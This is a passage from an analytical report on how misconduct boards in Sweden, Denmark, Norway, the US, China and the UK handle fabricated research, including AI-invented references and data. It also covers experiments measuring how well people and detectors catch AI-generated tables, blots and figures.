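Swedish outcomes have also varied. Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis* reports that the national misconduct board found misconduct in a thesis with 14 fabricated references. The thesis author denied using AI and blamed stress and the reference software. The errors appeared only in the reference list, not in the citations in the body of the thesis. The author kept the doctorate because the university had already approved the thesis.

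In 2026, the same board dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. The complaint alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. According to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026), Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and described the problems as "ordinary editing mistakes". The dismissal cleared her of misconduct but does not establish where the errors came from. It also does not show that boards generally accept such explanations, since the Lund author's did not succeed.

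Research misconduct rules may not cover false material in other academic work. Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* describes a professor at Lund who assessed a colleague's application for a senior academic title. An appendix listed ten of the applicant's articles, and nine of the entries were wrong. The professor had been comparing AI output with their own work and said they had attached the wrong appendix by mistake. The Swedish board rejected the complaint because such an expert opinion is not research. The dean could find no other clear procedure for handling the case. The professor withdrew the opinion and gave up the fee.

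The rules therefore differ on three points that decide many cases about hallucinated references.

| Rules | Is an invented reference fabrication? | Least culpable state of mind that counts | Required seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, as ORI applies them | Only where references are data or results | Indifference to a known risk | Significant departure from accepted practice |
| NSF | Only data or results, under the core definition | Indifference to a risk, even one the person did not fully realise | Significant departure from accepted practice |
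| Denmark | Yes, if undisclosed | Gross negligence | More than minor importance for the research |
| Norway | Yes, but often only at the edge of the term | Gross negligence | Serious breach of research ethics |

Bonde's manuscript would probably not have led to a misconduct finding under the HHS rule, because the references in its introduction were neither data nor results. In Norway, the outcome might have depended on whether he could find real sources for the ten passages. A researcher with colleagues in several countries could reasonably be unsure whether an unchecked reference is misconduct, and a penalty that people cannot predict is less likely to deter them.

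### Proving recklessness when software invented the material

Disputes about references do not arise when the software invents data. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot a spreadsheet of 40 patients and asks for a summary table. The chatbot returns a table describing 46 patients, and the researcher puts it in a paper. The six extra patients are made-up data under any of these rules, so the only open question is the researcher's state of mind.

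If the researcher noticed the extra patients and submitted the table anyway, the misconduct was at least knowing. If the researcher did not notice them, submitting the table was either reckless or an honest error. Recklessness under the HHS rule requires a known risk, and the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) adds that a departure from accepted practice is not enough to prove it.

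An email from the previous month complaining that the chatbot had invented patients in another table would be strong evidence that the researcher knew of the risk. Without such evidence, the researcher could say that they knew chatbots invented references but did not know that one might add patients to a real spreadsheet. This defence might work because ORI's test depends on the circumstances.

This defense would be less likely to work at NSF, whose Office of Inspector General judges recklessness by the standard of a reasonable person. A committee could ask whether a sensible researcher would have counted the patients, and the answer is surely yes. The Danish test of gross negligence seems closer to NSF's approach than to ORI's. The Danish board treated hallucination as a generally known problem, and its summary of Bonde's case mentions no evidence that he had personally seen a chatbot invent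 a source.

Under ORI's test, misconduct is easier to prove against a researcher who has attended AI training than against one who has avoided learning about AI. This difference should matter less as knowledge of hallucinations spreads, since claims of ignorance will become harder to believe. But better software could make recklessness harder to prove. A researcher whose chatbot has summarised 200 spreadsheets without a mistake has some reason to trust it with the next one, and a researcher who has an AI agent run a whole analysis has fewer chances to notice if it fabricates part of it unprompted.

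The meaning of "knowingly" is also somewhat ambiguous. ORI defines it as acting with awareness of the act, and the NSF Office of Inspector General lists pasting copied text as an example of a knowing act. Everyone who pastes a chatbot's table into a manuscript is aware of pasting it, so if that awareness were enough, almost no chatbot error could count as honest. The more sensible interpretation, supported by the exemption for honest error, is that the person must be aware of making up or misrepresenting data.

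Claims of honest error also need some support. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) explains that a university need not disprove such an error when there is no evidence of one. It also tells committees to consider whether the accused took reasonable steps to make sure the research was accurate, and whether they explain how the error happened or merely admit it. In AI cases, the obvious thing to ask for is the chat transcript, which might contain a routine request for a summary table or a request for six more patients who responded well to the drug. Even a fairly small check could defeat a charge of recklessness, since a researcher who had spot-checked ten of the 40 patients would look careless but not indifferent.

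The question of recklessness should hardly arise for the postdoc with the generated blot, because asking software for specific bands is a deliberate act. ORI also counts motive, such as a referee's demand, as a sign of intent. If a referee asks for a control experiment that normally takes three weeks and the blot arrives after two days, a committee has good reason to be suspicious.

Co-authors who never used the software are harder to judge. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* recounts a 2018 case under the earlier HHS rule in which an administrative law judge wrote that an author could be liable just for "recklessly" permitting false material to go into a paper. That rule did not define recklessness. Under the current definition, a university would have to show that the co-author knew of the risk, which may be difficult if the co-author didn't know that anyone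 had used AI.

The Norwegian professor argued that academics do not check their co-authors' references, and quoted a senior official at the institution who admitted never having done so. Granskingsutvalget rejected this excuse, holding that being both supervisor and co-author called for extra care and that missing the false references involved some negligence. But because the breach was less serious and the references looked real, it expected less vigilance than in a 2024 plagiarism case, where it had found a supervisor grossly negligent. AI routinely produces false references that look real, so the second reason may help many co-authors.

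Even when the law is clear, a board may be unable to prove that anyone made up the data. In another case from December 2025, which apparently did not involve AI, the Danish board considered an allegation of invented animal data. The accused had reported more animals per group than the files contained, and colleagues could not reproduce the measurements, partly because the accused had kept poor records. The board could not tell whether the accused had deliberately deceived others or had poorly understood the procedure, so it found no misconduct. By contrast, a library catalogue search can show that a cited book does not exist. A researcher who invents data with AI and keeps no records may therefore be less likely to be found guilty of misconduct than one who carelessly leaves a false reference in an introduction.

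## What integrity offices' case records show

US universities find research misconduct far more often than the federal government does. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the universities' reports in cases involving Public Health Service funding, but it rarely makes its own finding.

### How ORI closes its cases

ORI's *Annual Report CY 2024* and ORI's *Annual Report 2025* give the office's totals for each year.

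| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations that reached ORI | 713 | 446 |
| Total closures | 119 | 177 |
| ORI made its own finding of misconduct | 6 | 2 |
| University found misconduct, ORI declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |
| University investigated and found no misconduct, ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| Administrative closure, before any full investigation | 39 | 50 |

In 2024, ORI closed 49 cases in which a university had found misconduct. It made its own finding in 6 of them, about 12%, and declined to pursue the other 43. In 2025, it made a finding in 2 of 84, about 2%.

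Findings as a percentage of allegations mean very little, though they are even smaller, at 0.8% and 0.4%. ORI opens a case only when a university sends it a completed investigation report, and by then the allegation may be a year old or much older. The allegations and closures of 2025 therefore mostly concern different people. Between the two years, allegations fell by 37% while closures rose by 49%, and there is no reason they should move together. Many allegations also never become cases, for instance because the research had no federal funding.

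ORI declines to pursue a case when it thinks a separate federal finding is not warranted, the university's own penalties are sufficient, or both. Some of the people in those 82 cases may have lost their jobs, and others may have received only a written reprimand. ORI's totals don't separate the two reasons or show what the universities did.

In the earlier example with AI, the combined chance of detection and punishment had to exceed about 15% to deter a single fake. If a federal finding were the only penalty, and 12% of confirmed cases led to one, even certain detection would not be enough. So if penalties deter fabrication in US biomedical research, most of the deterrence must come from universities' penalties and bad publicity.

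Universities seem willing to find misconduct when a case reaches a full investigation. They did so in 61% of the fully investigated cases that ORI closed in 2024 and 66% of those it closed in 2025.

### Three years is the usual penalty

Federal penalties are also milder than a lost career. Retraction Watch (2026) cites an analysis that found ORI's most common penalty was three years of supervision or exclusion from funding, imposed in 65% of cases. The six findings of 2024 led to two debarments and five supervision plans, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so at least four of the six people could keep working with federal money.

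Chen-Yeh Ke, a former postdoc at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, got the usual three years of supervision, starting in February 2026. The Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2026) describes how he spliced, flipped and relabelled images of western blots and cells. He used one photograph of stained cells seven times to represent different experimental conditions. The images appeared in a manuscript he never submitted to a journal, but false statements based on them went into two progress reports to NIH, for 2019 and 2020.

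Before Ke can work on any research funded by the Public Health Service, ORI must approve a supervision plan. Under the plan, at least two senior researchers, neither of them his boss or a collaborator, check his primary data every three months. They also review his manuscripts and grant applications before he submits them, and report to ORI every six months. His employer must certify that the data come from actual experiments. A committee that asked for raw instrument files every three months would probably notice a blot that had none, so this would be a decent safeguard against AI-assisted fabrication, though it covers only people ORI has already caught.

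NIH's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2026) lists the same supervision terms for Andrade. It also describes a third false item in his applications, an electron microscope image that he falsely said came from a patient's blood serum.

After reading about the finding against Ke, the image sleuth Paul Brookes ran Ke's published papers through an AI tool that spots duplicate images, according to Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction*. He found that a 2019 paper in *Science Signaling* contained an image identical to one in an earlier study with the same first author. Four months after the sanction, the journal was retracting the paper, which was not among the documents in ORI's finding. This supports the earlier point that one exposed fake can endanger the rest of a person's work, although here a volunteer, not the government, did the checking.

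Both 2025 findings ended in debarment. Liping Zhang, a former assistant professor at Baylor College of Medicine, received a two-year debarment, according to the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2025). Her case involved image manipulation. Ryan Evanoff, a former scientific assistant at Washington State University, received a three-year debarment for falsifying or fabricating six DNA sequences, according to NIH's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2025).

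Evanoff's debarment is hard to justify as incapacitation. A draft of the university's report traced the manipulation to at least 2015. He left the university in 2019, and his colleagues had discovered the fabrication by 2020. When the ban began in June 2025, journals had already retracted two papers and he had been out of science for years, according to Retraction Watch. The ban may still have protected federal money if he had ever wanted to return, but a technician deciding in 2016 whether to invent a sequence would hardly have worried about losing grants in 2025.

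Few people are under federal sanctions at any one time. ORI's *PHS Administrative Action Report* (2026) listed 31 in February 2026, of whom 19 were debarred, four for life. ORI keeps records on more than 6,000 institutions, so most researchers have probably never worked with anyone on the list.

### Ariel Fernández's seventeen years

The heaviest recent penalty also took the longest to impose. In May 2009 Ariel Fernández, a chemist with an endowed chair at Rice University, gave a graduate student a PowerPoint file of figures for a manuscript. The student noticed that someone had pasted one image over another. When he moved it, the image underneath did not support the paper's hypothesis. He checked the other figures and concluded that many came from other people's published papers on unrelated experiments.

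ORI found that Fernández had fabricated or falsified results, including the synthesis of six chemical compounds, in 12 papers, four unpublished manuscripts, a presentation and three grant applications. The work dates from 2005 to 2009. On 25 March 2026, HHS debarred him for 15 years.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and Rice's investigation | May 2009 to June 2010 | About 13 months |
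| ORI's review | June 2010 to November 2022 | 12 years and 4 months |
| Appeal to an administrative law judge | November 2022 to May 2025 | 2 years and 6 months |
| HHS's final decision to debar | May 2025 to March 2026 | 10 months |

The university and the judge together took less than four of the 17 years. At the 10% discount rate in the earlier example, someone deciding whether to cheat would count a loss of 100 that comes 17 years later as a loss of only about 20. ORI asked journals to correct or retract 11 of the papers only after the final decision, when the oldest of them had been in print for two decades.

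Fernández denies the misconduct. He told Retraction Watch that ORI revived a dead case because he had published a paper in 2021 supporting a laboratory origin for the virus that causes COVID-19. As evidence he offered an email, apparently from an NIH researcher, threatening to do that. NIH later told Retraction Watch that it had no record of the email and did not believe it was authentic. Fernández's account offers an explanation for the gap, but ORI has not given one and did not answer questions about the case.

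Rice's settlement with Fernández may have mattered more for deterrence than anything ORI did. In the 2010 settlement, the university paid him $240,000, dropped its claims against him and agreed to issue no formal findings, and he agreed to leave in 2011. Rice had already sent ORI a 92-page report describing "repeated, deliberate acts of research misconduct". Losing an endowed chair is a serious penalty, but a colleague watching in 2011 would have seen a professor suspected of faking data leave with a large payment and no official finding against him.

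Long delays are not unusual, though 17 years is extreme. ORI took ten years to investigate Ivana Frech, formerly of the University of Utah, and then debarred her for three years. She sued, and a federal court ruled for the government in December 2025, when she had about eight months of the ban left.

### Fewer findings and fewer investigators

ORI made two misconduct findings in 2025, its fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). It usually makes about ten a year. The number of closed cases in which a university had found misconduct rose from 49 to 84, so a shortage of cases does not explain the drop.

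Staffing may be one reason ORI made fewer findings. Federal workforce cuts hit the office in early 2025, and a staff page from that March listed only two dozen people. ORI blamed staffing and the pandemic when it made just three findings in 2021. This time HHS said only that staff were working to become more efficient. Another possibility is that ORI chose to clear old cases quickly by declining them, which would explain why it closed more cases but made fewer findings in the same year. Declining an old case can be reasonable when witnesses have moved on and the accused has left research, but it also rewards anyone who benefits from the delay.

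The size of the backlog is unclear. ORI reported carrying 38 cases into 2024 and 231 into 2025. Its counts of new and closed cases don't explain the increase, so it has probably changed what it counts. If the later figure is right, about 250 cases were open at the end of 2025, which would take two years to close at that year's pace.

NSF's Office of Inspector General also lost its inspector general and deputy in early 2025, and Retraction Watch learned that most, if not all, of its research investigators were leaving. NSF needs investigators to apply its definition of recklessness, which may be the more demanding one.

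### No AI in the findings of 2026

ORI made three findings in the first five months of 2026, against Andrade, Ke and Fernández. Its list of updates showed no later findings by early December. None of the three notices mentions AI. All three people used older methods, relabelling, splicing, copying or flipping existing images.

We can learn almost nothing from these three cases about how common AI-assisted fabrication is. The most recent item in them is Ke's 2022 manuscript, so all of the conduct took place before chatbots were widely used or just as their wide use began. Andrade's case took about five and a half years from his second application to ORI's published finding. At that pace, a finding about an AI-generated blot in a grant application from summer 2024 would be published around 2030. ORI's August 2026 guidance on cases involving generative AI suggests that it expects some before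 then, at least at universities.

The older methods also left evidence that a generated image might not. According to the notice on Ke, two lanes of a blot had identical patterns of background noise, and the same cells appeared upside down in another figure. Fernández's student could compare the figures with the papers they came from, but an image generated from scratch has no original to find.

### China's paper-mill notices

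Chinese penalties are heavier and often faster. On 5 November 2026 China's National Health Commission published its sixth batch of paper-mill cases, 12 in all. *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026), an article on the Chinese science news site ScienceNet (科学网), carries the notice, which names the authors, most of them hospital doctors, and lists their papers, offences and penalties. The authors' employers set the penalties under 2022 national rules on investigating research misconduct.

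The 12 cases involve 19 people who were first, corresponding or sole authors. The corresponding author deals with the journal and is often the senior researcher. Fourteen of the 19 may not lead publicly funded research projects for ten years, and four received five-year bans. The remaining author was already in prison for something else, so the hospital took back only the academic award money for the paper. Most of the 18 banned authors also lost the right to apply for research prizes or promotion for some years, and their names went into a national database of serious violations. Middle authors usually got a formal warning, though a few lost access to public funding for a year.

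Three of the five-year and ten-year bans went to people who had bought experimental data from a paper mill for manuscripts that no journal had published. ORI can also act on unpublished work, as Ke's case shows, but it put him under supervision instead of banning him.

The ten published papers date from September 2017 to August 2024. The notice came between just over two years and nine years after publication, with a median of a little over four years. These figures are rough because the hospitals may have decided on the penalties some time before the commission announced them. The median is shorter than the delay in any of the US cases with known dates.

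China's rules also make some of these cases easier to prove. Buying or selling data or papers, having someone else write or submit a paper, and claiming authorship without contributing are each offences in themselves. In one of the 12 cases, involving an article on diagnosing elbow arthritis, the notice specifies only that a paper mill submitted the work, and both main authors received ten-year penalties. The hospital did not need to show that the data were false, because evidence of a payment or message to the mill would be enough.

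AI may remove that advantage, because a doctor who can generate a plausible manuscript at home doesn't need a paper mill and leaves no invoice. The offences in the November notice are purchases, commissioned writing and submission, invented or altered data, and undeserved authorship, and none is AI-assisted fabrication.

An earlier notice from 12 June 2026, reproduced in *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) as *编造研究过程、违规署名……12起科研失信行为被通报！* (2026), shows how the system handles researchers with many fabricated papers. One heart researcher at a provincial hospital was the corresponding author of seven of the 12 papers and received a lifetime ban from publicly funded research. The hospital combined the cases and applied the heaviest penalty once. One of the papers had come out in March 2025, 15 months before the notice.

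A researcher who fakes fifty papers still has only one career to lose, and this limit on deterrence appears in real cases. In the November notice, a doctor received the same ten-year ban for each of two fraudulent papers, so he apparently lost no additional funding for the second. Seven papers did bring a longer ban than one usually does.

The two Chinese notices alone cover 24 cases, against ORI's three findings in the same year, and the usual ban is much longer in China. This doesn't show that China takes fabrication more seriously than the US, because a notice includes only the cases that ended in punishment. Nobody outside the system can see how many complaints the hospitals dismissed, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the 12% and 2%.

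### Which authors China punishes

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific misconduct responsibility attribution*, studied a much larger set of Chinese cases, 550 medical papers from Ministry of Science and Technology notices covering June 2021 to May 2022. They recorded what happened to all 2,584 authors. The authorities held 1,462 (57%) responsible. One person could receive several penalties.

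| Penalty | Times applied |
|---|---|
| Loss of eligibility to review, nominate or be nominated | 855 |
| Formal warning talk | 545 |
| Public notice | 527 |
| Loss of eligibility for awards, titles or promotion | 499 |
| Fewer graduate students, or none | 359 |
| Termination of existing funding and recovery of money | 304 |
| Loss of expert titles or committee seats | 260 |
| Temporary ban from publicly funded research | 252 |
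| Suspension of funded work until the person corrects the problem | 78 |
| Loss of awards or job titles gained through misconduct | 23 |
| Entry in the database of serious violations | 11 |

The most common penalty barred people from honours and from judging other researchers, which probably matters less to a young doctor than to a professor. Funding bans were fairly rare. First and corresponding authors made up 77% of those held responsible, and fewer than a quarter of them could have received a funding ban, even if nobody else did. In the November 2026 notice, 18 of 19 first and corresponding authors received one. Entries in the national database used to be rare but have become routine.

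Either the penalties have become much heavier since 2022, when the current rules took effect, or the health commission's paper-mill cases are worse than the average case in the earlier sample. Both explanations are plausible, and 19 people is a small sample to judge from.

Peng and colleagues mainly studied who gets blamed. A first author was about 55 percentage points more likely to be held responsible than a middle author, and a corresponding author about 50 points. First and corresponding authors also received the most severe penalties. This makes sense for deterrence, since they gain the most from a publication, but it does less to encourage middle authors to question a colleague's data.

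They also report that authors on longer lists tended to be punished less severely. But the analysis of severity did not adjust for an author's position. Extra middle authors, who are unlikely to be punished, lower the average without helping the first author, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that a fabricator benefits from having more coauthors.

### British universities' own accounts

In the UK, much of the public information comes from employers. A national agreement on research integrity requires organisations that employ researchers to publish a short annual statement that includes the number of misconduct investigations they have carried out. The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Analysis of research integrity annual statements 2025* reports that consultants could find 78% of the statements for 2022/23 and 75% for 2023/24.

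Roughly a quarter of the British employers' statements were missing, and we cannot know whether those employers had more misconduct than the rest or were just less organised. The most common allegations were of plagiarism, failure to meet legal, ethical and professional obligations, and misrepresentation. Fabrication was not among them, whereas all six of ORI's findings in 2024 involved fabrication or falsification. Part of the difference must come from what each country counts. British employers report every kind of allegation, including breaches that US federal rules would not treat as misconduct, while ORI makes a finding only after a long screening process.

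Employers did not write these statements as research data, so it would be unfair to expect precise statistics from them. The statements are also unlikely to deter anyone, because a postdoc who reads that her university carried out four investigations last year learns very little about what would happen if she faked a blot.

### Cases that leave no trace

Integrity offices' records, such as ORI's totals and Chinese notices, include only cases that somebody reported, so they show what happens after a fake is detected but not how likely detection is. This matters more with AI, because the fakes that are hardest to spot will be missing from the count.

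Armond, Gordijn and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity cases*, note that institutions investigate most cases confidentially and often never disclose the result. They collected 238 cases from the academic literature up to 2018, well before generative AI, and found some information about the consequences for 141. Of these, 45% led to retractions, 35% to exclusion from funding, and 13% to dismissal or suspension.

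The funding figure is far higher than ORI's records would suggest. In 2024, ORI closed 49 cases in which a university had found misconduct, and only two of them, about 4%, led to debarment. The figure is probably so high because journals write about scandals. The ten best-known cases accounted for 132 of the 388 articles that Armond and colleagues reviewed. A scientist who knows about misconduct mainly from the news may therefore think that it normally leads to exclusion from funding, when it rarely does. If so, federal penalties may deter people somewhat more than the actual debarment rate would justify, as long as they don't know that rate.

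The totals also don't show whether sanctions deter fabrication. ORI's findings fell from six to two, but it declined to pursue 82 cases, so the fall is not good evidence of deterrence. University findings among closed cases rose from 49 to 84, which could mean that more people are fabricating, but could just as easily mean that ORI got through more of its old files. Testing whether a penalty deters would require measuring fabrication without waiting for complaints, perhaps by asking a random sample of authors for their raw data before and after the penalty changed.

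## Experiments on making and detecting AI fabrications

Experiments can measure the detection rate, which is missing from case records, because the experimenters know which items are fake. They ask people or software to pick out the fakes, then calculate the hit rate (the share of fakes flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of genuine items flagged).

Hit rates are the most direct evidence on p, the chance of detection in the inequality. They probably overstate p because somebody always checks in an experiment, which often doesn't happen in real life.

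### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a journal screens 1,000 papers, 2% of which are fabricated, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of honest papers. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes, but also 49 of the 980 honest papers. Only 18 of the 67 flagged papers, or about 27%, are fake. Most of the flags are wrong because honest papers far outnumber fakes.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 10% of the papers were fabricated, two thirds of the flagged papers would be fake, but if 0.5% were, only about 8% would be. The same detector could therefore be useful at a journal that paper mills target but nearly useless at one they ignore.

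False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a university punished everyone the detector flagged, a fabricator would face a 90% chance of punishment and an honest author a 5% chance. Fabricating would therefore raise an author's risk of punishment by 85 percentage points, and only that increase deters fabrication. A detector that flagged fake and genuine work equally often would deter nobody. ORI's guidance rules out misconduct findings based on a detector alone, but a flag can still delay a paper or start a rumour, and these consequences also deter less when honest authors face them too.

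### Invented tables and measurements

Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, tested whether software can spot papers with invented tables of results. They collected 1,012 recent papers on natural language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics. Their detector uses a small language model to measure how surprising a table's digits are compared with its headings, because a chatbot can easily copy typical headings but its numbers tend to look less typical. The detector also checks for repeated values and tidily sorted columns, which were more common in the fake tables than in the real ones.

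On papers it had not seen before, TAB-AUDIT caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o fakes with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, close to the rates in the example above. Huang and colleagues then tested it on 197 fakes from a newer model, GPT-5.2, and another 203 genuine papers. The false-alarm rate stayed the same, but it caught only 21.8% of the fakes. The newer fakes still scored as more suspicious than genuine papers on average, but most fell below the detection threshold.

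The earlier deterrence example required a detection rate of about 46%. TAB-AUDIT's detection rate is twice that for GPT-4o papers and less than half of it for GPT-5.2 papers, and neither model is current any longer.

People did not do well at telling fake tables from real ones. Three doctoral students in computer science looked at 25 of each, without the surrounding papers. They rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real table about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three students are too few to tell us much about reviewers in general.

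Invented measurements can also be too perfect. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared readings from a real electrical circuit with readings a language model invented for the same circuit. The invented voltage, current and resistance fitted Ohm's law to within a computer's rounding error. The real readings deviated from it by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. A perfect fit is suspicious only if the researchers say they measured all three quantities separately, because calculating the resistance from the voltage and current would also produce one.

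Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments unlike those they were trained on, but one circuit is not enough to support that broad a claim. A fabricator also needs only data that reviewers will accept, even if it isn't valid.

Patient records are harder to judge because no physical law connects a patient's age to the length of a hospital stay. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly current models the averages and ranges from 1,000 real hip-fracture records and asked each for 1,000 synthetic ones. They wanted to see whether such data could replace confidential records, which is a legitimate aim, and they did not test whether the synthetic records could be detected.

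Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the real averages almost exactly, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were somewhat further off. A reviewer who saw only a table of averages would have little reason to doubt any of the datasets. The correlations between variables, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, were less accurate. They were off by about 0.1 on average, and each model's largest error ranged from 0.26 for Gemini to 0.71 for Claude. Claude's data also included 24 patients who had received more rehabilitation than their time in hospital allowed, even under a generous limit.

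Impossible records like these are good evidence that something is wrong. Odd correlations are weaker evidence, because real hospitals differ from one another and a reviewer would need comparable real data to judge them. To check for either problem, the reviewer would need to see the individual records.

### Blots, tumours and microscope images

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, ran an experiment similar to the case of the postdoc with the fake blot. They used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 published images so that the apparent result changed. The images were western blots or photographs of tumours grown in mice. Strictly speaking, this is falsification rather than fabrication, because each fake started from a real image. The team then asked 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers, to judge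 the real and altered images.

The reviewers judged 38.5% of the fakes and 38.5% of the genuine images to be fake, so their verdicts gave no information about which images were fake. Luo and colleagues had discarded failed forgeries before the test, which made the task harder, but a fabricator would presumably discard them too.

Three commercial detectors, all designed for general images, did somewhat better. The best had a 79% chance of giving a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image. The second, Is It AI?, had a 73% chance, and the third did no better than guessing. In an older test, reported in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025), Is It AI? scored 90% on the same measure with blots that ChatGPT had generated in May 2024. Image generators have improved since then, which may explain the drop, but the two tests also used different kinds of images.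 Even in the older test, the tool wrongly flagged 22 of 48 genuine blots.

Blots from a specialised generator are even harder to detect. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAN-Blot*, built one to help develop better detectors. They showed 75 of its blots to two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher who had served on misconduct investigation committees. The experts failed to identify 81% of the blots as synthetic. Shao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the experts would have suspected a real blot.

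The same experts found something unrealistic in 44% of the generated blots, more than twice the share they identified as synthetic. They may have been right to hesitate, because faint bands, blurred edges and smooth backgrounds can look artificial but also occur in genuine blots.

Shao and colleagues also tried six general AI-image detectors on 360 generated blots that they had checked for realism. The best, Effort, caught 18.9%, but it wrongly flagged a larger share, 34.4%, of a set of genuine laboratory blots. Two detectors designed for AI-generated blots were also unreliable. Imagetwin and Proofig, which publishers use to screen submissions, flagged none of the generated images in a small trial.

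Fake figures outside biology are no easier to detect. For *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made about 150,000 fake figures, mostly charts of experimental results, with Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. They tested nine existing detectors, and the best caught 15.3% of the fakes but also flagged 11.3% of genuine figures. The detector Effort caught about 1% of the fakes and flagged no genuine figures, although it had flagged a third of the genuine blots in the other test. To know a detector's false-alarm rate, a journal would have to test the detector on the kinds of images the journal publishes.

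Training a detector on a generator's figures helps it catch many more of them, but it is still likely to miss many figures from a new generator. After Hu and colleagues trained the detector Effort on figures from OpenAI's and Google's generators, it caught 96% of OpenAI's figures and 93% of Google's, with a false alarm rate below 2%. When they trained it only on Google's, it caught 28% of OpenAI's.

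That advantage may not last, because published figures remain available for later checks. Someone whose fake passes today's screening could be caught by a better detector in 2030. This risk is some deterrent, but a weak one if the fabricator discounts distant losses as heavily as in the earlier example.

Scientists also struggle to spot AI-generated microscope images of nanomaterials. In a survey of 250 scientists, accuracy in telling them from real images was between 40% and 51%, which *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* describes as indistinguishable from chance. According to Chemistry World, the fakes were made with ChatGPT using simple text prompts. Participants could also answer "unsure", according to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter, a research cluster at the University of Hamburg. If the survey counted "unsure" as wrong, some of the apparent mistakes were admissions of doubt.

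### Why duplicate searches miss generated images

Most image misconduct cases so far have depended on reuse. The same picture, or part of it, appears twice under different labels, and a reader or a program finds the match. Software can find matches on a large scale by comparing every image in a paper with the others and with a database of published figures.

A matching background is strong evidence that an image was reused, because two separate experiments don't produce the same random specks. It is also easy to explain to a committee, which can put the two images side by side and ask the author to account for the match. Brookes found the repeated image in Ke's 2019 paper through such a match.

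Software that checks for duplicated images won't flag an image generated from scratch if there is no earlier image for it to match. A clean result therefore shows only that the author probably didn't reuse an image, not that anyone did the experiment.

Suspicion is hard to act on without a match. Image-forensics specialist Elisabeth Bik told *Nature* that she often sees papers where "these Western blots do not look real – but there's no smoking gun", as quoted in The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*. She added that looking weird is not enough evidence to write to an editor. Shao and colleagues' results support her caution, since genuine blots can look weird too.

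Duplicate searches are still worth running because many fabricators will keep using old methods, and the software can check images published long before AI generators existed. But if more fabricators generate images with AI, duplicates could fall while fabrication rises, and a journal that counted only duplicates would think the problem was getting better.

### Clues in the writing

Fraudulent papers differ slightly in their wording from honest ones. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, between 2013 and 2025. Software counted words of different types in each paper, and a statistical model used the counts to sort the papers into the two groups.

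The model classified 71.6% of the papers correctly. It caught 75.1% of the fraudulent papers but also flagged 32% of the unretracted ones. Some of the unretracted papers may be undetected frauds, so the true false-alarm rate could be slightly lower. Markowitz considers the method too weak to detect future fraud and suggests using language only as one signal alongside an investigation.

The fraudulent papers had fewer adjectives. Markowitz's explanation is that people describing research that never happened have fewer details to draw on. This pattern may not hold for AI-assisted fabrication, because a chatbot can write fluent descriptions of experiments that never took place, and many honest authors now use chatbots to edit their prose. The study covered fraud of any kind and did not test AI-written papers separately.

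The table applies the 2% base rate to the main tests. It treats each figure or blot as if it were a separate paper.

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAB-AUDIT on GPT-4o papers (Huang and colleagues) | 93.3% | 5.4% | 26% |
| TAB-AUDIT on GPT-5.2 papers (Huang and colleagues) | 21.8% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Researchers judging blots and tumours (Luo and colleagues) | 38.5% | 38.5% | 2% |
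| Effort on generated blots (Shao and colleagues) | 18.9% | 34.4% | 1% |
| Best untrained detector on figures (Hu and colleagues) | 15.3% | 11.3% | 3% |
| Effort on figures, after training on both generators (Hu and colleagues) | 94% | 1.7% | 53% |
| Word counts in fraudulent papers (Markowitz) | 75.1% | 32.0% | 5% |

Only the detector trained on the right generators would be correct more often than wrong. If Effort flagged a blot, the flag would be mild evidence that the blot is genuine.

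### References

Hallucinated references should be the easiest fakes to expose, because anyone can look them up, but there is less evidence on how well automated reference checks work. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites a catalogue by the AI-detection company GPTZero of 100 fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. The catalogue can't show what share of fabricated citations the checkers caught, because it leaves out the ones they missed. It also doesn't show how many real references they wrongly flagged.

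Small error rates add up over a paper's reference list. Suppose a checker fails to find 1% of genuine references, perhaps because they are old books or contain typing errors. If a paper has 40 references and the errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that the checker flags at least one genuine reference. A false alarm about a reference matters less than one about an image, because the author can settle it in a few minutes by sending a link or a scan of the title page.

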